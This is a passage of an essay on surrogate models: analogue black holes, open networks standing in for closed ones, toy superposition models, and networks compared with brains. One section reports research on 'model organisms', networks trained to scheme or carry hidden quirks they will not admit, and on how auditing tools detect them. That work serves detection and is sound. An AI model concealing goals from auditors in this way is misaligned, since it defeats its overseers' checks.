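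Crowther and colleagues reply that this begs the question. The argument works only if Hawking's equations describe real black holes, and physicists wanted to detect the radiation partly to find out whether they do. Experiments on fluids can support the claim that anything these equations accurately describe will radiate, but they don't show whether black holes are among those things. An engineer who uses a circuit to learn about a pendulum can check that the pendulum obeys the same equation, but nobody can do the equivalent check on a black hole.

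The defenders answered with a calculation that Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) had started to develop in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* before the critics' paper appeared. They consider a general claim, X, that small-scale physics makes no significant difference to Hawking radiation in any system. If X is true, the standard accounts of black holes and of each fluid are more likely to be right. A successful experiment on a fluid makes X more probable, which makes radiation from black holes more probable. The calculation doesn't assume that the equations describe black holes, but if nothing like X connects the two systems, the experiment is no evidence about black holes, even though the equations match.

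X has the same role as the shared mechanism in the mouse example, except that experiments on the stand-in can now change the probability of X. Suppose X starts at 0.6, and the standard account of black holes has a probability of 0.95 if X is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose each success is also 1.9 times as likely if X is true as if it is false, a figure Dardashti and colleagues use in one of their illustrations.

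| Kinds of fluid in which the effect appears | Probability of X | Credence in the account of black holes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.95 |

Each row requires new kinds of fluid, because a tenth experiment with a condensate would add much less than the first with another kind of fluid. The credence can never rise above 0.95, however many kinds are tested. If *x* is the starting probability of X, the largest possible gain is (1 − *x*) times the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which here is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Dardashti and colleagues call this *saturation* and think physicists could reach it after three or four successes. In this example, four successes provide 88 per cent of the possible gain.

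They also advise physicists to use materials they don't understand well, such as superfluid helium-3, rather than well-understood ones such as condensates. This makes sense if physicists would expect the effect in a condensate whether or not X is true, because seeing it would then be little evidence for X. But confidence in a result doesn't always make it uninformative. Suppose a physicist's credence in X again starts at 0.6, and she gives the effect a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false. If she sees the effect, her credence should rise to 0.75. If she had raised the first probability to 0.9 and kept the second at 0.3, she would have been more confident of seeing the effect, but seeing it should then raise her credence further, to 0.82. The proof behind the advice adds up the effects of several ways of becoming more confident, and this one has the opposite effect to the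 total.

Crowther and colleagues aren't persuaded by the calculation, because it assumes from the start that X has some bearing on black holes. They compare it to an argument about consciousness. Suppose someone thinks it very unlikely, but possible, that anything with the right organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. If every conscious human she meets makes this slightly more probable, she should become increasingly confident that the population of China, taken as a whole, is conscious. She would rightly object that she has learned nothing about that population as a whole.

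I think it goes too far to say that this version begs the question. Assuming that X would make black hole radiation more likely is weaker than assuming that black holes radiate, and anyone who learns from evidence has to assume some connection between the evidence and her hypothesis. But the critics are right that we can't learn from the experiments how strong the connection is. A physicist who suspects that Hawking's equations fail for black holes for some other reason might replace 0.95 with 0.3. Her credence would then start at 0.26, and no number of experiments on fluids could raise it above 0.30.

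Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, disagree with both sides. They doubt Dardashti and colleagues' assumption that X deserves a starting probability above one half. Unruh and Schützhold's calculation holds only under conditions that black holes may not meet, and Unruh and Schützhold themselves gave exceptions that seemed physically reasonable. Nappo and Cangiotti also reject the view that the experiments are worthless. They consider dumb holes an ordinary material analogy, like the one between mice and people, which can provide some limited evidence.

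Dardashti and colleagues had rejected that comparison because, in their view, a fluid and a black hole share only the form of their equations, not any physical property. By Hesse's standard, the analogy would then be purely formal and would give no reason to believe anything new about black holes. Shahbazi (2023), in *Analogue gravity and its scientific confirmatory role*, defends confirmation by appealing to structuralism, roughly the view that science describes the structure of things rather than what they are made of. On that view, a shared structure could be enough for confirmation, though physicists would still need a reason to think that black holes have it.

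A direct test may be possible. The lighter a black hole is, the hotter it should be, so a very small one might be detectable. Astronomers have been using the Fermi Gamma-ray Space Telescope to look for signs of small black holes left over from the early universe, but nobody had found one when Crowther and colleagues wrote their paper. They accept that if astronomers detected Hawking radiation from a black hole, physicists could use dumb holes to learn other things about black holes, as engineers use circuits to learn about pendulums.

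## Using one network to learn about another

Researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect the internals of its network GPT-4o, but they can send it questions and read the answers. This puts them in a much better position than physicists studying black holes. If they find something in a network they can inspect, they can test at least part of that finding on GPT-4o.

One reason to study a different network is that companies keep the weights of many widely used networks secret. Another is size, because a team that can afford to run a large network may not be able to afford all the ablations needed to explain it. Some behaviour also arises too rarely on its own to study. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether her methods would expose a network with a hidden goal trains one.

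### Open networks as stand-ins for closed ones

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how well some language networks can stand in for others. It compares eleven networks from four families. Anyone can download the Llama and Qwen networks, while the GPT and Gemini networks in the study run only on their owners' servers. In the main test, BoolQ, each network reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it.

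The servers report probabilities for the few most likely next words. From these, the team calculated the *log-odds* of the answer:

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Each log-probability is an output score minus a constant that depends on the scores of the whole vocabulary. An outsider can't work out the constant from a few probabilities, but it cancels when she subtracts one log-probability from another. The result, the log-odds, is the exact difference between the two output scores, and she can calculate it without seeing any of the network's weights.

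The team then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded the change in the log-odds, which they call the sentence's *attribution*. Suppose a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1, so the log-odds are 2.08. If removing the second sentence changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.22, so that sentence has an attribution of 1.86.

Two networks can agree in their log-odds (*prediction fidelity*), in their attributions (*attribution fidelity*), and in measurements taken inside them (*mechanistic fidelity*). The team scored all three with *r*², which is 1 if one network's values are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 if there is no linear relation. The table gives the median over pairs of networks. The last three rows cover only the five networks whose internals the team could access.

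| What they compared | Removing sentences | Removing single words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Attributions | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Attention | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Size of the internal shift | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Direction of the internal shift | 0.20 | 0.02 |

So networks often gave the same answer but differed in which parts of the text supported it. Measurement noise can't explain much of this for sentences, because repeated measurements of the attributions agreed at 0.91 or better. Removing a sentence shifts a network's final activations, but even a large shift changes the log-odds only if it has some component along the direction that separates "yes" from "no". The last two rows show that the networks mostly agreed on which sentences caused large shifts but not on the direction of those shifts, which is why their attributions differed.

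The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 is partly due to shared right answers. Two networks that usually get the answer right will both have high log-odds when it is "yes" and low ones when it is "no", and this alone produces a strong correlation. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, *r*² is 0.66 over all the questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the "yes" and "no" groups. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by answer for every pair, the medians for log-odds and attributions were 0.50 and 0.43 for "yes" questions, and 0.41 and 0.43 for "no" questions. Among questions that both networks got right, attributions agreed much better than log-odds, at over 0.5 against about 0.2. But leaving out the wrong answers narrows the range of the log-odds, which lowers their correlation, so this doesn't prove that networks agree more about reasons than about answers.

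The internal measurements were surprisingly poor predictors. Even the smallest Qwen network attended to the same sentences as the larger ones, but an open network's attention to a sentence barely predicted the effect of removing that sentence from another network's input (*r*² = 0.002). The best internal predictor, the direction of the shift, reached 0.26. Deleting sentences from an open network's input worked better, with a median of 0.40 for predicting the attributions of closed networks. The team didn't try activation patching or learned features, which might transfer better than attention does.

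A stand-in with mediocre average scores can still be useful if a researcher knows when to trust it. Researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's own answer. In the top third, Qwen picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for chance and 63 per cent for a simple rule based on word overlap. On the other prompts, Qwen was right only 47 per cent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which its guesses were reliable.

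### Whether two networks share a mechanism

Two networks can have identical attributions and still work in different ways. Devices A and B add their three numbers in different orders, but their attributions match on every input. For example, removing the 5 from 2, 3, 5 lowers both sums by 5.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that uses two networks' internals to estimate whether they do a task by the same method, without specifying the method. The researcher first finds each network's circuit for the task, then makes variants of each network by altering only the parts outside its circuit, so that all the variants of a network should share its method.

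Next she takes two variants of one network and one variant of the other, and measures how well a linear function can turn one variant's activations into another's. If the networks use different methods, the two variants of the same network should nearly always be closer to each other than to the third. If the networks use the same method, this should happen only about half the time. The score, *congruity*, is 0 if the two related variants are closer every time, 1 if they are closer exactly half the time, and 0.5 if they are closer in 15 comparisons out of 20.

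Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks from each. Networks made from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, although all 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate.

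They then gave language networks the same kind of sentence that Sutter and colleagues had used, in which the network has to name the person who receives something. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia networks, whatever their size. Congruity fitted these findings, averaging 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. To understand how Pythia-2.8B does this task, someone could apparently study Pythia-160M instead, which has about one-seventeenth as many weights.

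This is good evidence that different networks can learn the same mechanism, but the ones that did had the same developer, the same training data and a similar design. GPT-2 and Pythia differ, so an open network from one family may not explain a closed network from another. Low congruity is also harder to interpret than high congruity, because related variants of a language network have the same weights inside the circuit and may therefore be closer to each other than to an unrelated network that uses the same method with different weights.

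The scores don't have a fixed meaning across tasks either. GPT-2 predicting ordinary text had a congruity of 0.48 with GPT-2 identifying parts of speech, which is higher than the average among the sorting networks, but few people would conclude that predicting the next word mostly consists of identifying parts of speech. The test also requires a circuit for both networks, so nobody outside OpenAI can use it on GPT-4o.

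### Small networks built to isolate a phenomenon

Researchers can also build a network that does almost nothing except show the phenomenon they want to study. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) did this in *Toy Models of Superposition* to study *superposition*, their name for storing more features than a network has dimensions by letting the features overlap. They suspected that superposition is why single units often respond to several unrelated things.

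Their toy network receives a list *x* of feature values, most of them zero. It squeezes the list into a shorter one, *h*, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training determines *W* and *b*. Each row of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

With five features and room for only two numbers, the network could store two features perfectly and ignore the rest. It could also store all five imperfectly by pointing their arrows at the corners of a pentagon. Suppose each arrow is 1.2 units long and every entry of *b* is −0.45. If only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, the network outputs 0.99 for feature 1 and zero for the rest, which is almost exactly right. This works because *b* cancels the overlap with the two neighbouring features and ReLU removes the negative values of the other two. But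 if features 1 and 3 are both on, the network outputs zero for each of them and 0.44 for feature 2, which was off. Such mistakes are rare when the features are rare, so storing all five is worthwhile. When features are common, the mistakes outweigh the benefit of the extra storage. Elhage and colleagues found that trained toy networks do use superposition for rare features, but they were unsure how much of this would carry over to large networks.

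*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses almost the same toy model to make a numerical prediction. If a network with *m* dimensions holds many more vectors than that, the average squared overlap between them is about 1/*m*. The errors come from these overlaps, so doubling the number of dimensions should halve the error. The prediction held in the toy model for a wide range of feature frequencies.

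They then examined four families of language networks with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each word or word piece in the vocabulary as a feature, and its row in the final weights as the arrow. The average squared overlap was again roughly 1/*m*. After they allowed for error that doesn't depend on width, the remaining error was proportional to 1/*m* raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, where the toy predicts an exponent of 1. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, gave an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

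The main prediction therefore did well, but the overlaps are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Arrows pointing in random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so an untrained network would give the same result. The fall in error is more convincing, but Liu and colleagues mention a different toy model that predicts the same power of *m* because its parts do the same job with independent noise. They think that model applies mainly to networks with excess capacity.

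Other properties of the toys carried over less well to language networks. In one version, the toy network stores only the most common features and ignores the rest, which language networks don't do. Liu and colleagues got strong overlap in their own toy by using a training rule that pushes every arrow towards a length of 1. Language networks overlap strongly without such a rule, and the toy doesn't explain why. A perfectly regular arrangement like the pentagon is also no longer best when some features are much more common than others, as is the case with words.

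These toy models have influenced how researchers study large networks. In the pentagon, the weights connect feature 1 to the output for feature 2, even though the features are unrelated. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that avoiding such "interference weights" was their main reason for developing attribution graphs, which describe one prompt at a time.

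### Networks trained to have a fault

In AI safety, a *model organism* is a network that researchers have trained to show a fault. The name comes from the mice and flies that biologists study. In *three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward distinguishes them by purpose. Some reproduce the way a fault might arise. For example, researchers train a network on a narrow set of harmful answers and find that it behaves badly in general. Others reproduce only the fault, using a method that no company would use, such as training a network directly to scheme. The third type are worst cases for testing safety methods, and they only have to be harder to deal with than real faults.

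A fault implanted in a network may be a poor stand-in for one that arises in ordinary training, because the two may work differently. Common ancestry gives biologists some reason to expect shared mechanisms in mice and people, but an implanted hidden goal and one that emerged during training have no such shared history.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of implanting a quirk matters. They gave small language networks one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, including example conversations, invented documents, and *DPO*, which trains a network on pairs of better and worse answers. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the data for one of the network's original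 training stages. They adjusted the training so that networks with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

An investigator, itself a language network, then tried to identify the quirk using an *activation oracle*, a network trained to answer questions about another network's activations. It succeeded 41 per cent of the time on networks trained by the seven methods, but only 11 per cent of the time on those trained by the most realistic one. The team also trained "students", networks from a different family that learned a quirk by imitating a network that had it. The investigator succeeded 16 per cent of the time on students, and 6 per cent of the time when the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO. Shuffling the training data for the cake quirk made little difference.

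These networks all behaved in much the same way, yet a researcher could have concluded that activation oracles work fairly well or hardly at all, depending on which networks she tested. No simple rule would have corrected for this, because the ranking of the training methods changed from quirk to quirk and between base networks. The networks had only about a billion weights each and the quirks were trivial, so the numbers may be quite different for large networks with serious faults.

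Narrow training can make a fault too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the original networks, and the differences revealed the purpose of the training even on unrelated text. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount, the activation oracle did clearly worse in two of eight comparisons, clearly better in two, and about the same in four.

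Some model organisms can also be recognised from their outputs. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of networks with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to admit. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that 15 per cent of 18,584 responses from some of these networks mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from their training documents. One network talked about the fictional system when asked what had inspired the author of a book. The report also found that many organisms had become worse at following instructions. A reader replied that this is to be expected of networks trained to be poetic or flattering.

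Damage of this kind may also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 networks from the *Lottery* collection using the *logit lens*, which translates a network's internal activations into words. The quirk was easier to read in networks that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that real faults are always harder to detect than artificial ones. Wang and colleagues suggest preferring DPO and then moving every weight part of the way back to its original value:

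new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × trained weight

If training moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.4 and *q* is 0.5, the new weight is 1.2. The researcher looks for a *q* that keeps the fault while restoring most of the network's other abilities.

This answers the complaint about damage, but a healthy network can still have an unrealistic fault. Ward suggests building organisms in several independent ways and trusting the findings that hold for all of them. The reasoning is the same as for looking for Hawking's effect in different fluids, and it has the same weakness, because the organisms may all share something that real cases lack. For instance, most of them get their fault after the network has already learned language. The *Lottery* results also show that findings can differ between kinds of organism, which a researcher who had built only one kind would not have discovered.

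A model organism used to study worst cases doesn't need a realistic mechanism, but someone still has to give a reason to think it is harder to deal with than a real network. One commenter on Ward's post argued that a model organism can show that a failure is possible but can never show that it won't happen.

### Checks before carrying a finding over

The right check depends on the claim, and some claims require much more access than others.

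| Claim about the target | Check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the same answers as the stand-in | Compare the answers, separating questions by their right answer | Answers |
| It relies on the same parts of the text | Remove the same parts for both networks and compare the effects | Answer probabilities |
| It uses the same internal steps | Make matching interventions inside both networks | Weights of both |
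| A method that exposes a fault in the stand-in would also work on the target | Try the method on networks that acquired the fault in several ways | Weights of all the networks tested |

For each claim, the researcher should also find out how accurate she could be without the stand-in. If a rule about word overlap picks out the important sentences as often as the open network does, she has learned nothing from the network. She should test the stand-in on the kind of text she cares about, since two networks that agree about short factual passages may not agree about legal contracts.

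Some companies don't report probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families. If a network's answers vary from run to run, a researcher can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. Suppose it answers "yes" 88 times out of 100 with a sentence in place and 61 times without it. The log-odds fall from about 1.99 to 0.45, so the sentence has an attribution of roughly 1.5. But if the network answers "yes" all 100 times in both cases, she can't tell whether the sentence made a small difference or none, and she will need a harder question.

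## Using artificial networks and simulations to learn about brains

Neuroscientists who use an artificial network as a stand-in for a brain have much less to compare it with than someone comparing two networks, because a monkey can't report how probable it thinks an answer is and nobody can read the strength of every connection in its brain. Many of them train a network to do something brains do, such as recognising objects, and measure how closely its activity resembles recordings from a brain. Others build a simulation from the wiring of a real brain and test its predictions on living animals.

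### Scoring a network against a brain

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show a monkey or a person a large set of pictures and record the brain's response to each one. They may record single cells with electrodes or use fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain. They then run the network on the same pictures and save its activations. For a language network, they use text or speech instead of pictures.

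No unit in the network corresponds to a particular brain cell, so researchers need a way to translate between them. In *linear predictivity*, they predict each cell's response from a weighted sum of the activations *a* in one layer:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Researchers choose the weights using some of the pictures and test the predictions on the rest. The score is the proportion of the variation in the cell's responses that the predictions account for, and researchers often report only the best layer's score.

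*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, doesn't require fitting any weights. Researchers measure how differently each system responds to every pair of pictures, usually as one minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity. With three pictures, the results might look like this:

| Pair | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 |
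| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns, here 0.96. It is high because both systems respond similarly to the cat and the dog but differently to the car.

Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that started in 2018, averages many tests into one number. Some tests measure linear predictivity, and others compare a network's mistakes with those of people and monkeys. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues counted more than 200 networks on the leaderboard in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Brain-Score's tests of the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system important for recognising objects, relied on three monkeys and two very similar sets of pictures. Its developers described it as scoring how similar a network is "to the brain's mechanisms for core object recognition", which is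 a much stronger claim than saying that the network predicts the brain's activity.

Researchers have reported good matches between artificial networks and brains for vision, hearing and language, though *Neural Functional Alignment Space* (2026) notes that most studies cover only one of these. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compares individual network layers with human brains. In vision networks, layers three-quarters of the way through matched the brain's visual regions much better than layers one-quarter of the way through. The paper presents such matches as evidence of *convergent evolution*, in which unrelated things arrive at similar solutions. But convergence doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism. Birds and bats both evolved wings, but a bird flies with feathers and a bat with skin stretched between its fingers.

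### Good scores from the wrong features

Bowers and colleagues think high scores are poor evidence of a shared mechanism. They borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, who point out that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one. Genkin and Engel's landscapes with false hills and valleys also predicted new data well.

Networks often reach the right answer in ways that people don't. In 2020 Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues added a pixel, or a small cloud of pixels, that indicated the category of each photograph. Networks learned to classify the photographs by these pixels rather than by the objects, even when a person could hardly see the pixels.

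Marin Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether a network that relied on such a trick could still score well on RSA. They trained networks on photographs in which the position of a patch of pixels revealed the category, and compared the networks' activations with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. They could raise or lower the score by moving the patches. Suppose the monkeys' cells respond similarly to cats and dogs but differently to cars. If the patches for cats and dogs are close together and the patch for cars is far away, a network that responds only to patches will also have similar activations for cats and dogs. With the best placements, these networks scored about as well as networks trained on the photographs without patches.

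In unpublished work, the same team found that patches also greatly improved linear predictivity, wherever they were placed. Ordinary photographs can have the same effect without added patches. Elephants have a distinctive shape and distinctive skin, so a unit that responds to wrinkled grey skin can predict the activity of a brain cell that responds to an elephant's shape.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture by putting the texture of elephant skin on a picture of a cat. People call the result a cat, but one network classified it as an elephant with 64 per cent confidence, and "cat" wasn't among its top three answers. Brain-Score uses data from another of Geirhos's experiments, which compared photographs with line drawings, but it averages over all the conditions, so the score doesn't show whether a network relies on shape.

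Linear fitting also seems to favour networks whose activity varies in many independent ways, whatever that activity represents. Elmoznino and Bonner found that such networks predict brain responses better, even after allowing for the layer's size, its depth and how the network was trained. Untrained networks, which can't identify pictures, often predict brain responses fairly well too.

The rankings also vary with the test used. Bowers and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42 between Brain-Score's two tests of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. One network scored 0.783 on one test, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on the other, which put it outside the top 110. Weisberg's similarity formula has the same weakness, since its rankings depend on what the researcher decides to count.

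Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one aspect of a picture at a time and check whether networks and people respond in the same way. Networks have done badly in many such experiments. They can recognise some objects from their silhouettes, for example, but they have more trouble with roughened outlines than with rearranged parts, whereas people have more trouble with rearranged parts. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a network that did as well as people until the experimenters changed only the relation between an object's parts, for example by putting one part below another instead of above it. People then changed their classification, but the network didn't.

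The same post quotes an argument that researchers rarely run such tests because peer review rewards them for finding similarities between networks and people. That incentive may explain some of the enthusiasm for high scores, but it isn't evidence that any particular score is misleading.

### Replies from the defenders

Accurate predictions are useful even if they come from the wrong mechanism. In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to predict how visual neurons would respond to pictures it hadn't trained on, and it did much better than traditional methods. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* mentions that researchers have also used networks to design artificial pictures that control the responses of chosen neurons. A network whose predictions depended entirely on coincidences in one set of photographs would probably fail to produce such pictures. But these experiments change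 only the picture, so they don't show whether the steps inside the network match those in the brain.

In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues think that both sides argue about too broad a question. A network might explain how the brain organises its stages of processing without explaining how the brain learns. Researchers should say which features of their network they attribute to the brain, because only those need to be accurate. For instance, nobody claims that a layer has as many units as the matching brain area has cells, so a difference in those numbers isn't a fair objection.

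Many researchers claim that successive layers of a network correspond to successive brain areas. Sexton and Love tested this in 2022 by translating brain activity into activations and inserting them into a network, which is similar to patching, with a brain as the source. If the layers and areas correspond, activity from an early area should help the network classify pictures when inserted into an early layer. But even activity from early areas helped only when inserted into a late layer. This is evidence against this particular correspondence, and linear predictivity alone wouldn't have revealed it.

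Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that some networks are reasonably good mechanistic explanations of the visual system. They start from Kaplan and Craver's standard that the parts of an explanation must correspond to parts of the mechanism, and add two requirements. The explanation must be *runnable*, which means it captures enough of the causes to reproduce the behaviour. Researchers must also match it to a brain by the same principles they use to match one animal's brain to another's. Two monkeys don't have identical sets of cells, so researchers who combine data from both already have to work out how one brain corresponds to the other. On this view, a network needs to resemble a monkey's brain only about as closely as another monkey's brain does.

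Cao and Yamins treat every simplification as a hypothesis. One such hypothesis, supported by many experiments, is that neurons in the visual system behave roughly like a network's units. If neuroscientists find a better description of these neurons, they can build it into the network and repeat the comparison.

Requiring a model to run rules out a diagram of brain areas, but not a model with the wrong mechanism. Devices A and B, for example, both run and add three numbers correctly. Cao and Yamins therefore have to rely on the translation between network and brain to rule out wrong mechanisms, but a method that counts two monkeys' brains as similar may also count a network that only detects pixel patches as similar to a brain.

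Other defenders accept the criticism and want to improve the networks. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) reports that networks' strategies are becoming less like people's as networks get larger and more accurate, and proposes different training data and learning algorithms. Bowers and colleagues mention earlier attempts to train networks to rely more on shape, though these networks still tend to use small details of the outline. They also mention that networks trained on much more data, in one case 400 million images, make mistakes more like people's, but a large gap remains.

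Networks have also behaved like people in some controlled tests. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports an experiment that varied the energy of a stimulus, roughly its strength. People and networks responded in the same way, and the process that psychologists had proposed for people also explained the networks' behaviour. The paper suggests that the similarity may come from the stimulus itself, in which case very different systems would all show it.

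It isn't obvious how many such tests a network has to pass. In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) ask, for example, whether a network should have to reproduce visual illusions. They argue that researchers can't say what would prove a network wrong until they agree on which human abilities it is meant to reproduce.

### Whether better scores mean a more similar mechanism

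Networks that work differently can get similar scores for predicting brain activity, which suggests that the scores don't track mechanism closely. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine networks of different designs with human brain activity for 62 pictures of objects. All nine predicted the activity well after they had been trained and the researchers had fitted weights to the brain data. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports the same problem with 141 neurons from MT, an area that responds to motion. Linear predictivity hardly distinguished between the networks, though a stricter measure did.

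*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 networks against fMRI recordings of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos. Networks with different designs, training data and training objectives again got very similar scores. The best ones, measured by linear predictivity, matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did. This comparison favors the networks, because a scan of one person contains a lot of noise and a network's activations contain none. Höfling and colleagues set a considerably higher standard for the networks by averaging the scans of nine people and using the average to predict the tenth.

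In a different test, they scored the activity in one region of one person's brain against every visual region in another person's, as if the first region were a layer of a network. V1 in one person, for instance, resembles V1 in another, and resembles the other regions to varying degrees. Each region had a characteristic list of scores, which was very similar from person to person. A network layer that works like V1 should produce roughly the same list as V1 does.

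None of the 47 networks reproduced these patterns as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA networks, which are trained to fill in missing parts of videos, had the highest overall scores but did badly on the patterns for most regions. Their linear predictivity was about the same for V1 and the more advanced areas. Höfling and colleagues argue that a good stand-in for V1 shouldn't match later areas equally well, because those areas respond to more complex features.

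So a high score on one region poorly predicted whether a network would pass a stricter test of similarity. A network could pass the stricter test and still have the wrong mechanism, because that test too compares recordings without any intervention. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the usual scores may be enough for choosing a tool to predict brain activity, but that claims about how the brain computes need more evidence, including causal tests.

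A model that matches the brain better may not match behaviour better. Recurrent networks, in which activity can loop back through the same layers, account for brain activity better than networks without loops. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested whether they also behave more like people when objects are partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. The results were mixed, and network size mattered as well as the loops.

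### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Researchers make one by photographing thin slices of a brain under an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. The map of an adult fruit fly's brain contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron sends signals to another.

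This map is accurate but static, like a chart of San Francisco Bay. It can show that one neuron has 100 synapses onto another, but not whether the second will fire when the first does. That depends on whether the synapses excite or inhibit the second neuron, how strongly, how quickly the effect fades, and what other signals are arriving. Tracing paths through the map doesn't help much, because a single neuron may send signals to hundreds of others.

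Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, added a rule for how neurons respond and ran the whole brain as a simulation. Each neuron has a voltage *v* and an input *g*, which change as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

A neuron's voltage moves towards *v*₀ + *g*, where *v*₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts and *g* is the input, which fades over time. When another neuron fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts to *g* for every synapse it has onto this neuron, or subtracts the same amount if it is inhibitory. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52 millivolts.

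Suppose a neuron has 100 excitatory synapses onto another. When it fires once, it adds 27.5 millivolts to the second neuron's input, but this input fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The second neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts, so it does not fire. If the first neuron fires again 10 milliseconds later, the two effects overlap and the total rise would be about 7.8 millivolts, so the second neuron fires, which could not have been predicted from the wiring diagram alone.

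Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the numbers in their simulation from earlier research and set only the strength of a synapse themselves. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest part of the tube a fly eats through. The simulation therefore doesn't predict the size of MN9's response to sugar, but it can still predict which neurons carry the signal.

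The simulation simplifies the brain drastically. Every neuron follows the same rule, whatever its shape, and is silent until stimulated. Each either excites or inhibits all its partners, depending on the chemical it probably releases. The simulation leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons, as well as hormones and other slow chemical signals that would change how neurons behave when a fly is hungry.

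### Stimulating and silencing the simulated fly

Shiu and colleagues made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire at rates from 10 to 200 times a second. At the lowest rate, 45 of the 127,400 neurons responded, and at the highest, 455. To find the ones that matter for eating, they stimulated each of the 200 neurons that had responded most strongly, one at a time, and found that 47 could make MN9 fire. They then ablated the same 200, silencing each in turn while stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons. For 14 of the 47, this reduced MN9's firing by at least 20 per cent.

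Silencing one neuron usually had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak. When the signal was strong, other neurons could apparently carry it, so silencing neurons only under a strong signal would have made many of them look unimportant.

Earlier experiments on real flies identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its feeding tube. All ten responded to sugar in the simulation, and eight made MN9 fire. Five of the ten are necessary for a real fly's response to sugar. Silencing three of those five in the simulation reduced MN9's firing by more than 20 per cent, and silencing a fourth reduced it by less.

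The team also tested the simulation with their own experiments. They bred flies in which light activates a single type of neuron. They did this for 106 types in the part of the brain that controls feeding, then compared what each type did in real flies with what it did in the simulation.

| | Real rostrum lifted | Real rostrum didn't lift |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted it would lift | 10 | 1 |
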